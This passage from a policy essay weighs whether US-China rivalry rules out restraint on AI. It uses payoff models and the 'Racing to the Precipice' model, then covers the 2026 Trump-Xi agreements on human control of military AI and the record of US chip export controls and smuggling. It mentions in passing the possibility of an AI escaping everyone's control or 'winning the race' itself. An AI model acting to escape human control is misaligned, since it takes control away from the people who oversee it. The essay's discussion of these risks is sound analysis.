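Gwern also answered Kurzweil's objection that a ban would push the work underground. A modern chip factory would be hard to hide, partly because it needs huge quantities of very pure water. Smugglers could build smaller, cruder factories, but their chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which is what the regulator wants. Gwern thought terrorists could achieve little against well-protected chip factories, but a coalition of states could regulate them or, as a last resort, destroy them. Gwern also noted that nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's law in 60 years, so its long success did not prove that it would survive an attempt.

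Gwern wanted to delay brain emulation, but the analysis of chip factories applies equally to AI, because a regulator who controls the supply of chips controls it for every use. By 2012 anyone could read how a government might restrict chips, but advocates of a halt still lacked good evidence that AI would need very many of them.

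## Whether rivalry between the United States and China rules out restraint

A government that knows how to halt AI might still refuse to, for fear that a rival would carry on. Kurzweil and More gave this reason in 2000 without naming a rival, and American politicians now usually name China. The United States and China are clearly both building AI fast, but it is harder to tell whether either would lose by slowing down, because that depends on how dangerous the race is and on what each side expects the other to do.

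### When racing pays

A small game with invented numbers shows what a race must be like for restraint to be irrational. Two countries each decide whether to race for powerful AI or hold back. A country that races alone wins 10. If both race, each expects 5, and if both hold back, each gets 3 from slower progress. If anyone races, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs both countries 100 and leaves no prize. The expected results for one country are then:

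- It races and the other holds back: 10(1 − p) − 100p
- Both race: 5(1 − p) − 100p
- It holds back and the other races: −100p
- Both hold back: 3

| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the other races | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | 3 |
| 4% | 5.6 | 0.8 | −4 | 3 |
| 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 3 |

At 1%, both countries do better if both race than if both hold back, so neither has a reason to want a treaty. At 4%, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5.6 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 0.8 rather than −4 if the other races. But when both race, each gets 0.8, and each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that an AI race is unavoidable.

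At 10%, a country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, because restraint is worth 3 and racing is worth −1. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because racing is worth −5.5 and holding back is worth −10. Either mutual restraint or a race can therefore last, depending on whether the countries trust each other to hold back. Below 7/110, or about 6.4%, racing alone is worth more than 3, so a country should race even if it expects its rival to hold back.

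At a 10% risk, a country should hold back if it is at least 53% sure that its rival will too. At 20%, it need only be 21% sure, because racing is then so dangerous that holding back makes sense even if the rival probably won't.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.7%. Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if people built high-level machine intelligence. Many of their estimates would be well above either threshold, but they were for advanced AI in general, while p is only the danger that racing adds.

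Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI is, even if they are wrong. A president who thinks the risk is 1% will race in good conscience, but better evidence of danger might change his mind even if the rivalry stayed the same.

Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot rest on trust alone. Suppose that at 4% an agreement imposed a penalty of 5 on any country that raced. Racing would then bring 0.6 if the other country held back and −4.2 if it raced. Holding back would bring 3 and −4, so it would be better in both cases. The hard part would be detecting violations and enforcing the penalty.

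### If the other side races anyway

In this game, a country whose rival is racing should always race, however terrible the disaster. It bears the same risk either way, so the −100p cancels out and only the prize affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that players in the race to artificial general intelligence go ahead "as if the risk were not there" when a catastrophe would hit everyone and coming second is bad enough.

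That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% with one racer and 15% with two, because each cuts corners to beat the other. A country that joins the race then has an expected payoff of −10.75, while one that stays out has an expected payoff of −10. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so a country can do it without trusting its rival.

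In 2023, Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because another, Bob, might sprint. She wrote that whether sprinting makes sense depends partly on how much the danger rises as more people speed up, and on whether coming second would be a small loss or a major disaster. She also thought the AI itself might win the race.

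Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguished what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments can race to build AI even though going fast may be bad for them. She compared them to rival cities, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same, when nobody is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city gains nothing from having the biggest horse if that horse is full of soldiers.

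Grace doesn't specify what is inside the horses, so her argument doesn't prove that racing is a mistake. It does show that a rival's speed alone doesn't justify racing. A supporter of racing can answer that leaders who wrongly think they must race will still do so, and that a country has to deal with the rival it has. But discussion can correct a mistaken belief, even though it couldn't remove a true prisoner's dilemma.

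*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the numbers behind it. It argues that racing means giving up some safety for speed, that the rewards of winning may be smaller than supporters think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. These papers and the pessimistic ones disagree mainly about three things that nobody has measured: how large the danger is, how much each racer adds to it, and how bad it is to come second.

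### Close rivals and safety

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice", published in a journal in 2016 after an earlier version in 2013. In the model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

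A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. To the losers it is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity: at e = 1, a team minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster. The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities is simple enough to solve in a few lines. Call the leader's advantage in capability d and its level of safety s:

1. To overtake, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and expects about s − d.
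2. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e).
3. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − d is no larger than s(1 − e), which means that s is no larger than d/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity were half as great, the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%.

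Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can letting teams know more about one another's capabilities. The second finding conflicts with diplomats' usual assumption that openness calms a rivalry. But the model leaves out nearly everything diplomats do. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and care only about who builds the first powerful AI.

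The model implies that a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful without losing its lead, and that the pressure on it comes from its nearest competitor. For an American company, that competitor is usually another American company.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping most recently met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

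The two leaders talked about AI very differently that day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

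Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the race. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its limits on the AI chips available to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the tighter limits among the threats to the improved relationship.

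The Shenzhen meeting followed others in Beijing in May and Washington in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication about AI risks among the results of those two meetings, alongside tariff cuts and an extended trade truce. On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Chip controls were not up for negotiation, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal. The Chinese side called the exchanges on AI "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

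By the end of that week, the two governments had agreed to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

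*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10, Bessent described a somewhat larger program, in which he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. If they do, each government will learn something about how the other decides that a model is dangerous, which it would need to know for any later agreement on limits.

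None of these agreements requires either country to build AI more slowly. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported during the September visit that both leaders had rejected calls from American technology companies for a slower pace. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

Some commentators have compared the alert channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same summer. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Bitter rivals can therefore make agreements that serve them both, but an arms race can continue for many years alongside such an agreement.

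### Contacts before 2026

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks about AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

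Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, affirming in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the understanding included no way to verify compliance. It was still the first time the two leaders had jointly accepted a limit on what AI may do. The Shenzhen understanding extends the idea to other major military operations.

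Trump and Xi met only once in 2025, in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and concentrated on tariffs, rare earths and soybeans. The Chinese account listed AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the leaders announced no agreement on it. Three meetings and an alert channel in 2026 are therefore a real change, and it came under an American president who opposes regulating AI.

### Proposals for everyone

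China's government has put forward several plans for governing AI worldwide. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

China's plans for governing AI closely fit its own interests. They promise poorer countries access to AI and set no limit on how powerful a model may become. The 2023 initiative also opposed technological monopolies and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious complaint about American chip controls. China's government has offered to regulate AI jointly with other countries but has never offered to stop developing it.

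American policy has moved away from such bodies. In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration and the United States refused. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected any centralized international control of AI.

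The calls of November 2026 faced the same division. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and neither did Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

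Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose such a framework, and the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. Smaller countries might agree on shared testing without them, but could not bring about a halt that way, because the leading developers are in those two countries.

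### What China's leaders want from AI

The case for racing assumes that China's leaders, like American companies, are racing toward superintelligence. There is evidence for this. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing a type of AI whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI".

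Chinese companies have been less ambiguous about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his goal was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that this was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The Chinese government almost certainly knows about these ambitions, and it has not stopped the companies from pursuing them.

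Official policy puts much more weight on using AI throughout the economy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of that August set a target of 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90% by 2030. That summer Xi also publicly questioned whether every province needed to build industries in AI and computing power, which would be odd if he were leading a crash program. In Shenzhen, Prokerala reported, he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged countries to use AI to upgrade their industries.

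American officials have sometimes been quicker than their Chinese counterparts to describe a race to superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence first. Two months later Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

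On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's leaders want growth, military strength and independence from American technology, and that they let companies pursue superintelligence but have not made it a national goal. Outsiders know little about secret programs, so this judgment could be wrong. China's priorities could also change quickly, particularly if its leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

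An emphasis on applications would make a deal easier in one way, because a country that can get most of what it wants from existing models loses less by giving up stronger ones. In the game above, raising the value of holding back together from 3 to 6 would lower the danger at which trust is enough to sustain restraint from 6.4% to about 3.6%. But leaders who think of AI mainly as factory software may see little danger in it, and would then have no reason to accept inspections. Xi's repeated calls for human control suggest some concern. However, Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports that in September Xi spoke of preventing "misuse and abuse", which points to harmful users more than to an AI that escapes everyone's control.

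### How large the lead is

The best American models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. They were still some months behind late in the year. Companies don't release some of their strongest models, so the true gap may differ from the gap between released models. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, a gap that would matter more as training runs grow.

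House Speaker Johnson warned that if the United States stopped, China would overtake it. That is plausible for a long halt but much less so for a short delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is well within a seven-month American lead, but it would apply again with every generation of models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, two or three 90-day waits would use up the whole lead.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, because they learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers as training material. If Chinese companies depend on American models that heavily, faster American progress also speeds up theirs, but nobody knows how strong this effect is. Chinese laboratories also make discoveries of their own, so a long American pause would probably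 let them catch up.

### Rivals in the same country

The race that began in late 2022 was between American companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025 because Google's newest model was doing so well, and China had little to do with that decision or the earlier ones.

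In her *TIME* article, Grace pointed out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune may care a lot. A company that says it must hurry because of China may also be hurrying to beat an American competitor. The public cannot easily tell these motives apart, and the company has an incentive to cite China.

The two rivalries need different remedies. Congress could require all American companies to slow down on the same day without asking Beijing, but no authority above the two governments can enforce a bargain between them, and they distrust each other. In terms of Armstrong's model, such a law would remove the leader's nearest competitor, and the leader could then use some of its lead over China to improve safety. The law would not help with a halt of many years, which would require China's cooperation.

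### Predicted, but was it unavoidable?

The early critics correctly predicted competition, and Joy's hope, which depended on having no enemy to race against, has not lasted. But the critics were less accurate about who would compete. The leaders are large companies in the United States and China, whose governments know where to find them, rather than the rogue states and terrorists that McGinnis and Kurzweil feared.

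The stronger claim, that rivalry makes restraint impossible, has much less support. It holds only if the danger is low enough to make racing worthwhile, or if the rival would race whatever it was offered. Experts disagree widely about the danger. No American government has offered Beijing a mutual slowdown with inspections, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to one. In September Xi rejected a slower pace, which is some evidence that he would refuse, but he was responding to American executives who could not promise that their country would slow down.

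The diplomacy of 2026 offers mixed evidence. The two governments can agree about AI when the agreement slows neither of them down, which is more than one would expect from a strict reading of the race argument. They have not yet tried to agree on anything that would slow either of them. If an American president proposed a verified limit on both countries and Xi turned it down, the critics would have a much better case than they have now. If Xi accepted, Washington would still need a way to detect cheating, and its most direct experience of keeping AI technology from those who want it comes from its chip controls.

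## Chip export controls as a test of whether AI can be restricted

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These export controls are the closest thing to a test of the early critics' claim that no government could keep AI from people determined to build it. The test is imperfect because the US government wants to stay ahead of China and has never tried to stop AI, and it lets American companies buy as many chips as they can afford. But the controls show how well a government can withhold an essential input from a rich and determined buyer.

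### What the rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each chip a performance rating, which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is the same.

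The first rules restricted chips that had both a rating of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower connections, and sold it legally in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, which made those sales illegal. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's rating.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate rating | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
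|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | No from October 2022; case by case since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Yes until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Yes until April 2025; with a license since July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | No at first; case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | No |

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it outside China: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

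The controls also cover chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on some less advanced equipment. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore has to make its best chips on older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

Foreign companies must obey many of these rules too. A company anywhere that makes certain goods with American technology needs an American license to sell them to restricted Chinese buyers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software, so TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, has to turn away Chinese orders for restricted designs. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another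 country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A handful of governments can cut off most of the supply of AI chips because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing machines. Tracking a chip after its sale is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip, detect its diversion through another country, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power online. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

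### Four years of tightening and loosening

The controls have not tightened steadily. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across most of the world. The rule also covered the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of the most powerful closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

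The rules on the H20 changed even faster. The administration required a license for it in April 2025, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock, and relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension for a year.

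Trump made a much larger concession on December 8, 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export to China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the official terms in January 2026. It ended the presumption that officials would refuse a license for chips rated below 21,000, if their memory speed was also below a limit. Exporters had to show that American customers would not have to wait, and that they would ship no more than half as much of a product to China as within the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before the chips left the country.

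Few H200s reached mainland China at first, and by the summer Chinese regulators were the main obstacle. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The American government had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, but the regulators wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. They allowed shipments to Hong Kong, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) estimated that 600,000 chips were waiting there in November.

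That month the Trump administration tightened the rules again. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license for advanced American chips if it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined rating of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024.

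The new rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

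The US government was trying to increase chip sales while also closing off access to rented computing power. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the head of BIS had pressed his staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales to China faster.

### How many chips got through

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, though nobody knows the number to within a factor of two. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s.

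Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted some of them as unproven, and then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. It guessed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This method gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

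About 90% of those publicly reported chips come from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment says only that $510 million of it reached China. The other case rests on press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could account for at its data centers. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of those 50,000 chips went to China.

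Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But their agreement is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

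Prosecutions continue, and on October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on charges involving more than $300 million of equipment. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases used shipping and payment records to reconstruct events months or years later. Arrests may deter other smugglers, but they come after the chips are already running in China.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's, which would give China about 9% of the world's total. On that estimate, smuggling added substantially to China's computing power but left it far below American levels. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which was often legal until November 2026.

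### What China can make for itself

China's chipmakers have grown quickly, but from a low base. Huawei, the largest, expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Nvidia once supplied most of the Chinese market, but its chief executive said its share had fallen to zero.

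Huawei's output is still tiny by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, this also compares Chinese factories with Taiwanese ones. The market research firm TrendForce, summarizing the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, gives similar shares of 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls even though the analysis assumes that Huawei doubles its production each year, because Nvidia is growing faster.

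Analysts disagree more about the cause of the shortage than about its size. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that SMIC has plenty of capacity to make processors for Huawei, and estimates that even millions a month would take less than half of SMIC's advanced production. That leaves memory as the bottleneck. If so, the December 2024 restriction has recently limited Huawei more than the older limits on machines have, and it will matter less once Chinese companies learn to make good memory. Epoch AI expects their gap in memory to narrow by 2030.

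Forecasts of Huawei's progress have also needed revision. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei to release no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei moved the release of the 960's training version forward by nine months, but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

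Chinese developers have complained of shortages too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. Companies that are behind have a reason to blame their equipment, but Chinese executives also have a patriotic reason to play down the effect of American sanctions, which makes these admissions more believable.

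### Why a large shortage produces a short delay

For a country with 9% of the world's AI computing power, China's average lag of seven months may seem surprisingly short.

Part of the explanation is how fast everyone's computing power grows. Suppose leading developers use four times as much each year to train their best model, and a rival always has some fixed fraction of what they have. The rival then reaches any given level later by log(leader's computing power ÷ rival's) ÷ log(4) years:

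- With half as much: log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5 years, or 6 months
- With a tenth as much: log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months

So if computing power were all that mattered, a government that cut its rival's computing power by nine-tenths would still gain less than two years. China's delay has been even shorter. Its developers may be putting a larger share of their chips into a few important models, renting chips abroad, training more efficiently, or training their models on the answers of American ones. Each of these would shorten the delay, but nobody has measured by how much.

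### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that because the controls aim to limit China's AI, people should judge them by how much computing power Chinese developers have, but often don't. A new Huawei chip or a better Chinese factory matters little if that total stays small.

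The main example on the other side is DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that could reason through difficult problems, and many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. The company had reported spending only $5.576 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Allen, an analyst at CSIS, explained in testimony to Congress that this figure covered only the final, successful run of the first stage of training, and left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the later stages. DeepSeek had also used H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to fit just inside the 2022 limits. Its success shows that the first limits were badly drawn, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do without good American chips.

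DeepSeek trained V3 very efficiently, perhaps partly because chips were scarce. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Chinese developers also took more interest in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Around major American policy events, they made 0.143 more copies of each Chinese language-model project per week on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 0.012 more of each American project.

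The difference between the countries is clear, but the Chinese increase is only one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues report an association and do not claim to have proved causation. The research trend is especially hard to attribute to the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls. Chinese researchers would surely have done more work on language models after that even without the controls, and much of it would have been on making the models cheaper.

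The controls also probably don't account for all the growth in Chinese chipmaking. The Chinese government had made technological self-reliance a national priority years before 2022. By 2026, it was also keeping Nvidia's H200 out of the mainland after the United States had agreed to allow its sale. Chinese protection therefore contributed to Huawei's sales that year, as did American restrictions. The strongest argument that the controls backfired is that they may have helped persuade Beijing it needed this protection.

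Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different periods. A chip shortage can hold back this year's models and also create customers for a domestic industry that ends the shortage in 2030. Whether the controls were worthwhile for the United States depends on how much the years before the shortage ends matter. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power by 2028 will value the delay far more than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

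### What evidence would settle the dispute

The prices of smuggled chips would help show whether the controls are working. Epoch AI reports that these chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei's chips worked as well at normal prices. If the premium disappears while the controls remain, Chinese chips have probably become a good substitute. A rising premium would suggest the controls are working, unless prices are rising everywhere. EconoTimes reported that one mainland seller's asking price for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, but a single quote is weak evidence.

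A better test would be to let Chinese companies choose freely between American and Chinese chips. If they still bought Huawei's, the controls would have created a lasting competitor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years most of them will prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. The H200 licenses could have provided this test in 2026, but Beijing limited imports, so the companies couldn't choose freely.

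Chip scarcity probably helped Chinese developers become more efficient if their training methods have improved faster since 2022 than those of American developers, who also benefit from getting more out of each chip. If both improved at the same rate, the controls probably made little difference. Companies in both countries would have to reveal much more about how they train their models before anyone could tell.

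### Leaky, reversible and still effective

Kurzweil predicted that a ban would push technology underground, and a black market worth billions of dollars did appear under the chip export controls, but it supplied only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, and these controls are far from watertight.

Yudkowsky and McGinnis expected the means of building AI to be so cheap and widespread that no authority could withhold them. The chip controls are strong evidence against that expectation. China has vast wealth, excellent engineers and a government committed to self-reliance, yet after four years its companies still cannot get as many advanced chips as they want. A terrorist group or a lone hacker would have far more trouble getting them.

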